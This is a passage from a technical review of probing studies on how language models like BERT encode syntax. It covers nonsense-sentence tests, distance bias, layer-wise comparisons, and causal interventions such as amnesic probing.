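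The structural probe did worse. Its score was the rank correlation between predicted and true distances in the tree. The strongest simple baseline ignored the words and always predicted the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 on the nonsense sentences, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from simply linking each word to the next.

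Guessing a typical tree works well partly because there are few possible trees. By Cayley's formula, n words can form nⁿ⁻² undirected trees, which is 125 for five words, and some of these are much more common than others. If the probe must also predict a root and one of 36 relation types for each link, there are 5 × 125 × 36⁴ possibilities, or just over a billion. Guessing is therefore less likely to succeed when probes predict directed, labelled trees.

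The drop on pseudowords has at least one cause besides their lack of meaning. BERT's tokenizer probably splits most pseudowords into pieces, and the researchers used the vector of the first piece. The ending that marks a pseudoword as a verb or a plural is in the last piece, so a probe on the first piece may miss it, as with the Finnish case endings that Ács and colleagues studied.

Using real words in odd combinations avoids this problem. In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak replaced content words with others that had the same detailed grammatical tag, turning "the company is being acquired" into "the freezer is being adjourned". For each sentence he generated ten candidates and kept the one whose words were least likely to occur together. He then ran Hewitt and Manning's structural probe on 500 of the new sentences that an automatic parser had analysed the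 same way as the originals. UUAS fell from 76.4 to 52.4. On 68 sentences whose structure two human raters judged unchanged, it fell from 78.2 to 56.6. Accuracy fell most for links between two content words, as one would expect if the probe used meaning, but it also fell for links between determiners and nouns.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, found much smaller drops. They made nonsense versions of treebanks in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian by replacing words with others that occurred elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to their head and the same relations to their dependents. This prevents errors such as giving "sleep" an object. Language-specific rules corrected details such as "a" and "an". Annotators accepted 73 to 87 per cent of the sentences as grammatical, depending on the language,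 compared with 0 to 36 per cent for an older method that did not consider dependencies.

The probe in this study predicts directed, labelled trees. These are its scores for finding the head of each word, with multilingual BERT and with mGPT, a multilingual text-generating model:

| Language | BERT, normal | BERT, drop on nonsense | mGPT, normal | mGPT, drop on nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
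| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

On nonsense sentences, the probe on BERT kept 95 per cent of its score in English, and every trained model beat the baselines by at least 15.9 points on labelled trees. At least three quarters of these sentences were harder for the models to predict than the originals, so the nonsense did affect the models. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning.

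In the treebanks of Arps and colleagues, however, a probe could still use the knowledge that a word such as "chef" is often a subject. The substitution breaks up familiar combinations of words, but each new word must have filled the same role elsewhere, so a noun in subject position is one that also occurs as a subject in other sentences. When Arps and colleagues dropped the requirement that roles match, the probes did worse. This could be because more sentences were ungrammatical or because the words' usual roles no longer helped.

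The English results for BERT models show how much depends on the method of making nonsense:

| Replacement words | Probe and measure | Normal | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| pseudowords | perceptron probe, UUAS | 78.9 | 67.1 |
| real words, chosen to be unrelated | structural probe, UUAS | 76.4 | 52.4 |
| real words, chosen at random from those with the same role | directed probe, correct heads | 74.2 | 70.4 |

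The studies also differ in their probes, versions of BERT and source texts, so the table can't show which difference matters most. Chervenak picked the least related words, which may partly explain his larger drop. But all three drops show that the scores on ordinary text depend partly on meaning or familiar word combinations.

A probe's poor results on nonsense sentences do not show whether the encoder represents the tree less well in those sentences or the probe has learned to rely on the wrong clues. Training a second probe on nonsense would help to distinguish these explanations. If it did well where the first one failed, the tree must have been in the vectors. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* recommends this test, but there were too few pseudowords to run it. The method of Arps and colleagues uses ordinary vocabulary and could supply the training sentences.

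### Closeness in the sentence

A structural probe may connect words just because they are close together, since its training data is strongly skewed towards links between adjacent words. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the structural probe and the Polar Probe, which they trained on about 11,800 ordinary sentences. They used layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

Their 80,000 test sentences had one to three levels of nesting and came from three constructions. The last column below, calculated from the examples, gives the distance from each subject to its verb, where 1 means they are adjacent.

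| Construction | Example with two levels | Distance from subject to verb |
|---|---|---|
| prepositional phrases | the mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | mouse–moves 7 |
| centre-embedding | the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | mouse–moves 9, cat–chases 5, fox–protects 1 |
| right-branching | the cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | 1 for all three |

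Sentences with more distance between subject and verb usually also have more nouns, so the researchers also lengthened simple sentences with adverbs, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves". These sentences have no noun competing with "mouse", so competition cannot explain the drop of about 0.4 in accuracy at a distance of three words. The Polar Probe's accuracy declined more slowly than the structural probe's, possibly because the Polar Probe also has to learn the type of each relation and so relies less on distance.

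The probes produced more wrong parses than right ones even when the sentence had only a single prepositional phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet are big". They tended to link the verb phrase to both "keys" and "cabinet". A tree has no loops, so these two links rule out the correct link between "keys" and "cabinet". A score that checks only the link between subject and verb would miss this error, because that link is present. The problem was milder in BERT-large, whose attention runs in both directions.

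The Polar Probe also made more mistakes when the last noun had the same grammatical number as the subject. It therefore seems to benefit from agreement, which helps identify the subject when only one noun matches the verb. Changing the verb to the wrong form increased the errors further.

The other two constructions help separate the effects of distance and depth. In right-branching sentences, every subject is next to its verb, but accuracy still fell with depth, although it recovered somewhat for the deepest clause. In centre-embedded sentences, the deepest subject is the closest to its verb, and accuracy was higher for the inner links than for the outer links. Distance therefore had the larger effect when the two conflicted.

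Distances between the raw vectors did as well as either trained probe on the innermost link of the centre-embedded sentences, such as the link between "fox" and "protects". Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute this to the two words being adjacent, so good results on the deepest clause of such a sentence are weak evidence that a probe can handle nesting.

Other results favour the probes, which clearly beat the raw vectors and the linear chain on ordinary text. Their accuracy also hardly depended on surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it. The researchers infer that probes should do better on nonsense than on long or deep dependencies. The small drops that Arps and colleagues found fit this prediction, but Chervenak's large drops do not. Surprisal describes one word in its context, so it may not capture how much a probe benefits when two linked words are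 related in meaning.

A researcher can check for this shortcut by reporting accuracy by distance and by testing sentences in which a wrong noun is next to the verb. Diego-Simón and colleagues also suggest training probes on controlled sentences with more long and deep links. If this improved accuracy on new constructions, the bias towards nearby words would have come at least partly from the probe's training. If it did not, the models might represent those links poorly, or in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

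### Training and test sentences that are too alike

Suppose a grammar with 20 templates generates 10,000 sentences, and a researcher divides them at random into training and test sets. Every template will almost certainly occur in both. A probe trained on "the cat that can meow will sleep" may then recognize the template in "the dog that can swim will eat" without having learned anything that applies to other templates. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) argues that several deliberately biased splits give more realistic estimates of performance than several random ones.

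With artificial sentences, the simplest solution is to withhold whole templates from training, as Warstadt and colleagues did in MSGS. Treebank sentences have no templates, so Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) sorted them by difficulty instead in *Test Harder than You Train*. They trained probes on easy examples and tested them on hard ones, a design they call an extrapolation split.

The hard examples might be difficult for any probe, so a control probe trained on the full range of examples was tested on the same hard ones. The gap between the two probes' scores shows the effect of withholding hard examples from training. The smaller number of training sentences was not the main cause of the gap, since randomly removing half of an ordinary training set lowered the score by at most one point.

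Several definitions of difficulty were tried with BERT-base. Long sentences contain many easy words, so sentence length made little difference to part-of-speech tagging, where the gap never exceeded three points.

The distance between a word and its head mattered far more. The task was to name the relation between them, and every test pair was at least five words apart.

| Distances in the training data | Highest accuracy at any layer |
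|---|---|
| 1 only | 46% |
| 1 and 2 | 62% |
| all | 85% |

A probe that recognized grammatical relations in general should not need training examples at every distance. But part of the gap may arise simply because some relations rarely hold between adjacent words. In "the cat that can meow", the relative-clause relation links "cat" to "meow", three words away. A probe trained only on adjacent words would have few examples of this label and could hardly learn to use it. Restricting both sets to relations that are common at all distances would remove this problem.

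In the most informative split for part-of-speech tagging, the probe trained on words with their most frequent tag, such as "love" as a verb if that is its more common use, and had to label words with an unusual one. Its accuracy was 23 to 42 points below that of an ordinary probe on ordinary test data, compared with 11 to 35 points for the control. It did especially badly in the lowest layers, where it seems to have relied on the word itself, and better in the higher ones.

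Kunz and Kuhlmann also defined difficulty by how slowly a probe learned an example or how large its loss was. Splitting the examples in these ways produced large gaps that are hard to interpret. Selecting the examples with the largest loss is also partly circular, because those are the ones that similar probes get wrong.

As with ambiguous training sets, a low score on an extrapolation split doesn't prove that the information is missing from the vectors, because the probe may have learned another rule that fits the easy examples. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept this risk because they think probing studies more often overestimate what the vectors contain.

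### Comparing rules before training the probe

A researcher can look for most of these shortcuts before training anything:

1. List every rule that gives the right labels for the training sentences, including rules about word order, neighbouring words, distance and meaning.
2. Apply each rule to the test sentences and calculate its accuracy, as if it were a probe.
3. Keep only the test sentences on which at least one of these rules disagrees with the tree, and report the probe's accuracy for each type of sentence.

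If a probe learns to find the subject of "moves" from simple sentences such as "the mouse moves", many rules fit its training set. For example, the probe could pick the first noun, the noun nearest to the verb, or the first noun after the last "that" (or the first noun in the sentence if there is no "that").

| Test sentence | First noun | Nearest noun | First noun after the last "that" | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
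| the mouse by the cat moves | mouse | cat | mouse | mouse |
| the cat believes that the mouse moves | cat | mouse | mouse | mouse |
| the mouse that the cat chases moves | mouse | cat | cat | mouse |
| the fox believes that the mouse that the cat chases moves | fox | cat | cat | mouse |

On equal numbers of the first three types, the first and third rules would each be right 67 per cent of the time, so a probe would have to do much better than that. All three rules fail on the fourth type, but testing on that type alone would not be enough, because a rule that picked the second-last noun would get every sentence right. That rule fails on the second type, where it picks "cat". The researcher should therefore keep several types and require a high score on each, since a high average can hide a complete failure on one type.

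Word choice can also give away the answer. Cats chase mice more often than mice chase cats, so each noun should appear equally often in every position, including in sentences such as "the cat that the mouse chases moves". Agreement is harder to exclude because the subject of a grammatical sentence always agrees with its verb. No test sentence can therefore make agreement point only to the wrong noun, but giving all the nouns in a sentence the same number prevents the classifier from using agreement to tell them apart.

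## Comparing layers and models

To make a layer curve, a researcher trains the same kind of probe separately on each layer, using the same sentences and labels, and plots the score against the layer number. BERT-base gives 13 points, counting the input embeddings. People usually read such curves as evidence that the low layers encode word order and the higher ones encode the syntax tree. Lin and colleagues report two curves that seem to show this. Over the first four layers, their probes get much better at finding the main auxiliary, and from layer 4 they get worse at finding the n-th token.

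### Finding the n-th token

For this second task, Lin and colleagues used newspaper sentences of 10 to 30 tokens, with 21,142 for training and 2,999 for the final test. For each n from 2 to 9, they trained the same kind of perceptron to pick out the n-th token. They left out n = 1 because the first token is always the classification token.

The input embedding with its position vector set an upper limit on accuracy, and the embedding without that vector set a lower limit. Layers 1 to 3 were close to the upper limit, with near-perfect accuracy for every n. From layer 4 onwards, accuracy dropped sharply as n increased. Lin and colleagues conclude that BERT-base discards much of its positional information between layers 3 and 4, possibly in favour of hierarchical information.

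They think the decline with n partly reflects how sentences begin. Only a few parts of speech are common at the start of a sentence, so a probe can use part of speech to narrow down the candidates for the second token, but this helps little with the ninth. Some of the accuracy that remains in the higher layers may therefore come from information about part of speech rather than position.

"Discards" is also too strong, because a linear probe can fail on vectors that record position exactly. Suppose one coordinate of each vector holds the token's position p, and the other coordinates are unrelated to it. The probe's score is then

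score = w·p + b

which either rises or falls all the way along the sentence. The highest score always goes to the first or last token, so the probe never finds the fifth. Now add a second coordinate that holds p². A linear probe can then find any n, because

−(p − n)² = −p² + 2np − n²

is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant, and it is highest at p = n. Accuracy goes from 0 to 100 per cent although p² adds no information to p. To find out whether position really disappears after layer 3, a researcher could fit a regression that predicts p itself, or train a small nonlinear probe.

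The two curves are not independent evidence either. Because their training set was ambiguous, the main-auxiliary probes used whichever signal was easier to read. If position becomes harder to read at layer 4, the probes will rely more on the hierarchical signal there, even if that signal was just as strong at layer 3. BERT-base's main-auxiliary probes did become nearly perfect at layer 4. Training probes on sentences that rule out the linear rule would show whether the hierarchical signal was already readable in earlier layers. If these probes did well at layer 2, the rise in the original curve would reflect the loss of positional information rather than the first appearance of hierarchical information.

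Lin and colleagues also compared layers without a classifier, by measuring how much of a verb's attention weight falls on its subject and how much on a distractor noun:

confusion = −log₂ (weight on the subject / weight on both nouns)

The score is 0 if all the weight is on the subject and 1 if the two nouns have equal weight. It tended to fall in deeper layers, which fits the usual claim. But its average over all layers was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the type of sentence, and even 0.81 means that only 57 per cent of the weight is on the subject. The score also rose at layer 4, where the positional probes start to fail, and the researchers do not explain why.

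### The pipeline claim

Language software used to label parts of speech, then parse the sentence, then work out semantic roles (who did what to whom), and then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) uses eight edge-probing tasks to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order, and summarizes the results for each task in two ways.

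One summary comes from a probe on a learned mixture of all layers, with weight s_ℓ on layer ℓ. The other comes from a series of probes, each of which can use one more layer than the last.

```
centre of gravity   Σ ℓ · s_ℓ
gain at layer ℓ     Δ_ℓ = score(layers 0 to ℓ) − score(layers 0 to ℓ−1)
expected layer      Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ       (sums start at layer 1)
```

Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech came first in BERT's layers, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The syntactic tasks depended on a few layers, while the semantic tasks used nearly all of them. The general order was the same in BERT-base and BERT-large, at about the same relative depth.

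The two summaries give different locations for the information. In BERT-large, the gains for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. At layer 0, for example, the probe labelled 89 per cent of parts of speech correctly.

The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes for BERT-base's lower layers labelled "Toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organization (the sports team) only after the semantic-role probe identified Toronto as the thing being smoked.

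Jawahar and colleagues similarly concluded from their ten sentence tasks that BERT-base captures surface information in its bottom layers, syntax in its middle layers and meaning in its top layers. The table gives the best layer for each task by accuracy and the best layer by margin over an untrained BERT.

| Task | Category | Best by accuracy | Best by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence length | surface | 3 | 3 |
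| which word the sentence contains | surface | 4 | 4 |
| depth of the tree | syntax | 6 | 6 |
| phrases at the top of the tree | syntax | 7 | 9 and 10 |
| neighbouring words swapped | syntax | 9 | 9 |
| tense | meaning | 9 | 9 |
| number of the subject | meaning | 6 | 9 |
| number of the object | meaning | 7 | 1 |
| a noun or verb replaced | meaning | 12 | 12 |
| two joined clauses swapped | meaning | 9 | 9 |

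Only the surface tasks are distinct from the rest. For some tasks, the choice of best layer also means very little. Accuracy on tense stayed between 89.5 and 90.0 per cent from layer 5 to layer 12, so almost any of these layers could have scored highest. For the number of the object, the best layer moves from 7 to 1 because of one odd baseline score. The untrained network scored only 50.4 per cent at layer 1, compared with 63.5 at layer 2.

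### The statistical challenge

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested both claims in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* For the ten sentence tasks, they used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. The best layers correlated with the order surface, syntax, meaning at τ = 0.596, but at only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. They also questioned the categories, since tense and grammatical number are arguably matters of syntax or word form.

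For the eight edge-probing tasks, the expected layer correlated very strongly with the order of the pipeline (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity did not (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). So only one of the two summaries clearly supports the ordering. Niu and colleagues object to that one as well. Layer numbers put the layers in order but don't measure equal steps, so they consider it a fallacy to average them. An invented example with four layers shows another problem:

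| | Gain at layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Task B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |

Both tasks gain most from layer 1. Task B has a higher expected layer only because its remaining gains are spread out, and layer 2 has no special role. The real data closely resemble this example. Niu and colleagues point out that six of the eight tasks gained most from layer 1 and the other two from one of the next three layers. They argue that the results fit a parallel arrangement equally well, in which every kind of information is present throughout the network and semantic information is spread more evenly.

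Their own probe, GridLoc, learns for each sentence how much weight to give every layer and every token. They trained it with 20 random seeds. The correlation with the pipeline was again moderate across all ten tasks (τ = 0.503) and weak without the surface tasks (0.134). The layer with the most weight varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.6 layers for tree depth and 2.4 for tense. The choice of token was much more stable. On nearly every task, the probe gave the most weight to the same token at every layer, such as the verb for tense.

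The evidence still supports a weaker claim than a pipeline, which is that the tasks Tenney and colleagues call semantic keep improving through more of BERT's layers than the syntactic tasks do. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a similar pattern for a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT, where the overall order is pipeline-like but the information for each task is distributed across layers. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, describe the view that syntax comes before semantics as the emerging consensus and partially confirm it with other methods.

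### Order within the tree

*Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the expected layer to parts of a single tree. It trains structural probes on mixtures of layers 0 to ℓ and scores edges inside local phrases, such as the subject's noun phrase, separately from edges that link the main verb to its direct dependents. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the local phrases had the lower expected layer, a pattern the paper calls bottom-up construction.

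Length may explain part of the difference. In "the concert caused a major stir", the edge from "caused" to "stir" spans three words, while no edge inside a noun phrase spans more than two. Structural probes find short edges more easily, so a researcher would have to compare edges of equal length to control for this. The study also used only sentences with a single clause, so it provides no evidence about relative clauses.

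Hewitt and Manning found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined, but in *Derivational Probing* it levelled off without declining. *Derivational Probing* attributes this to its mixtures of layers. A probe that can still use layer 7 should not get worse when layer 12 becomes available, except by overfitting. Cumulative curves therefore show when information becomes available but not when it fades.

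The choice of test sentences also affects how probe accuracy varies across layers. Jawahar and colleagues masked a verb and trained a probe to predict from the vector at that position whether the verb should be singular or plural. They grouped the test sentences by how many nouns between the subject and the verb differed from the subject in grammatical number.

| Layer | No such nouns | One | Two | Four |
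|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 94.4 | 53.0 | 33.0 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 95.5 | 73.8 | 58.0 | 48.9 |
| 12 | 94.1 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 46.4 |

On the easy sentences, layer 1 is within five points of the best layer. On sentences with one misleading noun, layer 8 beats layer 1 by 35 points. Ordinary text consists mostly of easy sentences, so its layer-by-layer curve will make syntax seem to emerge in earlier layers than it does for sentences that require it.

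### How often the middle layers win

Graichen and colleagues identified 56 probing studies that report where in a transformer probes recover syntax best, most often the middle layers. They add that these studies usually describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers but also present in others, and that the line between "middle" and "upper" is somewhat subjective.

The tally is weaker evidence than 56 independent confirmations would be, because so much of this literature is about BERT. Agarwal and colleagues covered a wider range of models, training structural probes on every layer of 32 models. Accuracy typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half. Accuracy did not always change smoothly from layer to layer. In T5 3B, an encoder-decoder model, most layers had a low UUAS, but layer 13 exceeded 0.7.

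### When the measure changes the winner

Even with the same vectors and the same probe, the ranking of two layers can depend on the measure. These are results from Hewitt and Liang for linear part-of-speech probes on ELMo, with the control scores calculated from the other two columns:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

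Layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher than layer 2 on accuracy, but layer 2 scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity (accuracy minus the control score). Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1's small lead in accuracy may only reflect how easily the probe can identify words from that layer.

Layer 2's lead in selectivity comes entirely from its lower control score, so it doesn't show that layer 2 represents part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang say that layer 2 was more selective with every probe, but in their figures for finding heads, the bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Its accuracy was also higher on layer 1, at 89.7 against 84.5.

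A more direct way to compare neighbouring layers is to measure what the upper layer adds to the lower one. The conditional score of Hewitt and colleagues can do this if the lower layer is used as the baseline. This score can be positive even if the upper layer scores lower than the other by itself.

### Which word's vector holds the property

A layer curve also doesn't show which tokens hold the information. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested this with five-word sentences such as "the lawyer questioned the judge". They trained probes to predict a property of a target word from another word's vector, for instance using the vector for "questioned" to predict whether "lawyer" is singular. The verbs were in the past tense, so their form did not depend on the subject. Probes on static GloVe vectors scored at chance for every word except the target, which confirms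 that the other words on their own did not reveal the property.

Each probe had one hidden layer of 1,024 units and was trained on 4,000 sentences. On the final layer of BERT-base, probes recovered the subject's number and animacy well from every word in the sentence, including "the". They recovered the subject's gender almost perfectly from the subject itself, but only about 75 per cent of the time from the other words. In GPT, which processes text from left to right, probes recovered the subject's animacy more easily from the later words than from the subject.

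Distance did not explain these results. When Klafka and Ettinger lengthened the sentences, as in "the lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", the pattern for BERT hardly changed. The identity of the other words was harder to recover than their general features. Classifiers chose the right subject from 30 candidates well above chance but far from perfectly.

A good score on one word's vector is weak evidence that the property is stored only there. GridLoc gave most weight to the verb when predicting tense, but Klafka and Ettinger could recover tense from other words too. GridLoc's weights show where a probe finds the property most easily, but other tokens may encode it too.

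The same question arises for the main auxiliary. In "the cat that can meow will sleep", BERT may mark "will" as the main auxiliary, or it may mark "sleep" as the main verb and pass some of that information to "will". A researcher could test this by training probes on every word at every layer to see where the distinction between main and embedded clause first appears. If it appears at "sleep" in an earlier layer than at "will", that would favour the second possibility, though it would not prove that the information passes from "sleep" to "will".

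### Comparing two models

Comparing models raises further problems, and one is that their vectors differ in size. A linear probe has 769 parameters on BERT-base and 1,025 on BERT-large, so it can memorize about a third more random labels on the larger model. Fixing the size of the probe's output does not remove the difference. Agarwal and colleagues used 256 output dimensions for two of their three syntactic probes, and the matrix for such a probe has about 197,000 parameters when the vectors have 768 numbers and over a million when they have 4,096. Researchers can first reduce all vectors to the same length, but this may remove more useful information from one model than from another, so it is better to report results with and without the reduction.

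Tokenization can also favour one model, because the choice among word pieces affects only the words that a model's vocabulary splits. Klafka and Ettinger avoided this by using only nouns and verbs that were single tokens in every tested model's vocabulary. In the n-th-token task, tokenization also changes the labels, because n counts word pieces.

Deeper models also have an unfair advantage when only the best layer is reported, because they have more layers to choose from. If every layer of two models had the same true accuracy, and each measured score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 12 layers would score about 0.8 points too high on average, and the best of 24 about 1.0. The real inflation is smaller because all layers are tested on the same sentences, so their errors are not independent, but the deeper model still benefits more. Choosing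 the layer on development data removes this advantage. Agarwal and colleagues chose it on a treebank's test set, which inflates the chosen layers' scores on that treebank but not the scores in their main comparison, which used other sentences.

None of these problems readily explains why BERT-large's probes did so much worse than BERT-base's at finding the subject in sentences like "the queen bee can sting the boy". The two models share a vocabulary, and the failure occurred at every layer, so neither tokenization nor the choice of layer can be responsible. BERT-large also does not seem to encode less syntax in general, since Hewitt and Manning recovered trees from it more accurately than from BERT-base.

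On the development set, which included sentences like "the bee can sting the boy", BERT-large's probes almost always scored the subject above the object. So when they wrongly chose "boy" in the longer sentence, adding "queen" must have lowered the score for "bee", raised the score for "boy", or both. Comparing the raw scores before and after adding "queen" would show which. If the gap between the models remained after repeated runs of the probes, testing separately pretrained copies of both models would show whether it comes from BERT-large's size or from one particular training run.

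## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A linear probe can identify the main auxiliary almost perfectly from most layers of BERT-base, but BERT may not use that information when it predicts words. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the model's vectors. Probing can establish only that a property is decodable, because BERT's output does not depend on the probe. BERT uses the property if changing it in the vectors changes the output, so testing for use requires making that change.

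### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a probe recovered tense even when every main verb in the training data was in the past tense. They ran the same test for subject number and object number, using training data with only singular subjects (102,452 sentence pairs) or only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

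The table shows the probe's accuracy for one recurrent encoder after training on such data and on equal amounts of ordinary data. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
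| number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making the property useless hardly changed the probe's scores. The probe beat guessing by 13 to 19 points even when the encoder had to learn its word vectors from the constant-property data, possibly because only the main verbs were restricted to the past tense. Other verbs could vary, so the encoder could still learn something about verb forms.

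An artificial task removes this complication. The inputs were strings of the letters a, b and c, and one string "followed" from another if both began with the same letter, a or b. The letter c had no bearing on the answer. The researchers inserted c into a random half of the strings, and a probe could still tell from a string's vector whether it contained c, with accuracy well above chance. Encoders with smaller vectors did equally well on the main task, but the probe was less accurate on them. Large vectors seem to have room for details the task does not require, and BERT-base's vectors, with 768 numbers each, are larger than any in this experiment.

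BERT's own training task is less restrictive, since almost any grammatical information can help predict a missing word. These results therefore suggest only that a probe's score cannot show whether BERT uses syntax, not that BERT does not use it.

### Correcting a network with a probe

Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to change a language model's vectors while it was reading. The model had two LSTM layers of 650 units. In sentences where it later chose the wrong verb form, probes for the verb's number were already less accurate at the subject, so the researchers intervened there:

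1. Train four probes to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell of each layer.
2. Run the network up to and including the subject, then stop.
3. Compare each probe's prediction with the correct answer, and calculate how the error would change with each number in the vector.
4. Move the vector a small step in the direction that reduces the error.
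5. Let the network read the rest of the sentence as usual.

For a logistic probe with weights w, predicted probability p and correct label y, the step is

h′ = h + η (y − p) w, with η = 0.5

so the vector moves along the probe's own weights, and moves further when the probe is more wrong.

In "an official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unmodified network gave the incorrect "suggest" a slightly higher log probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75). After the correction, "suggests" scored higher, at −5.69 against −6.44 for "suggest". The scores of the words in between hardly changed, so the correction did not disrupt the network in general.

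On a small test set of 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, the network chose the correct verb form in 32 ordinary sentences (78.1 per cent) before the correction and 35 (85.4 per cent) after it. On the nonsense variants, the number correct rose from 261 (70.7 per cent) to 279 (75.6 per cent).

The correction at the subject affected the choice of verb several words later, which is evidence that the network reads grammatical number from the direction the probe found. The improvement does not mean that the network became better at finding subjects, because the correction uses the right answer. A comparison with an equally large step in a random direction would have made the evidence stronger, but the researchers do not report one.

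### Removing a property by projection

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information about linguistic properties from BERT-base's representations. If BERT uses a word's part of speech to predict the word, deleting that information should make its predictions worse.

Suppose a linear probe has found a property along a direction w of length 1. Subtracting the part of the vector that lies along w gives

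h′ = h − (w·h) w

and then w·h′ = 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish anything. For a probe with several rows of weights, collected in a matrix W with independent rows, the projection is

h′ = P h, where P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

A new probe may still find the property along another direction. The method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore trains another probe on the projected vectors, removes the directions that probe uses, and repeats until a linear probe scores within one point of the majority-class baseline. Elazar and colleagues then passed the final layer's projected vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words.

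Deleting dozens of directions could damage BERT's predictions no matter what those directions encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives BERT's accuracy in predicting words when they were visible and when they were masked.

| Property removed | Directions removed (visible / masked) | Visible, random | Visible, property | Masked, random | Masked, property |
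|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dependency relation | 738 / 820 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| part of speech, 45 tags | 585 / 675 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| part of speech, 12 tags | 264 / 240 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| type of named entity | 133 / 95 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| start of a phrase | 36 / 35 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| end of a phrase | 22 / 52 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

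Before any removal, BERT correctly predicted about 94 per cent of visible words and 57 per cent of masked ones. The clearest result came from removing information about the 12 parts of speech, which lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did. BERT then replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final", as one would expect if the part-of-speech information were gone.

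Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency relations matter for word prediction too, but this is their weakest result. Removing the relations took out up to 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number of random directions hurt prediction almost as much. For masked words, the number of directions to remove exceeded 768, so both removals erased the whole vector and the scores were identical.

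Of the six properties tested, phrase boundaries are the closest to a constituency tree. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent for always guessing the majority class, yet removing this information slightly improved the prediction of visible words. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal harmed prediction (p = 0.87), although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

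The effect of removing a property also depends on the layer. When the researchers removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, BERT's predictions of masked words worsened most at layers 5 and 7 for the start of a phrase and at layer 6 for its end. By the last layer, BERT may already have used this information. Later layers can also rebuild what a projection removes. When the researchers removed information about the visible words' parts of speech (12 categories) from any one of the first seven layers, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points. BERT may therefore use a property even when removing it has little effect on the output, because later layers may have recovered it from the surrounding words.

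### Moving a verb into a relative clause

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) describes the intervention closest to the main-auxiliary task. Lin and colleagues' probes had to distinguish an auxiliary in the main clause from one in a relative clause. Ravfogel and colleagues changed the information about this distinction in BERT's vectors and measured the effect on verb agreement.

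In "the skater that the officers love ___ happy", the masked verb is outside the relative clause, so it should agree with "skater" and be "is". If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb form, a vector that wrongly encodes the verb as inside the clause should make "are" more likely.

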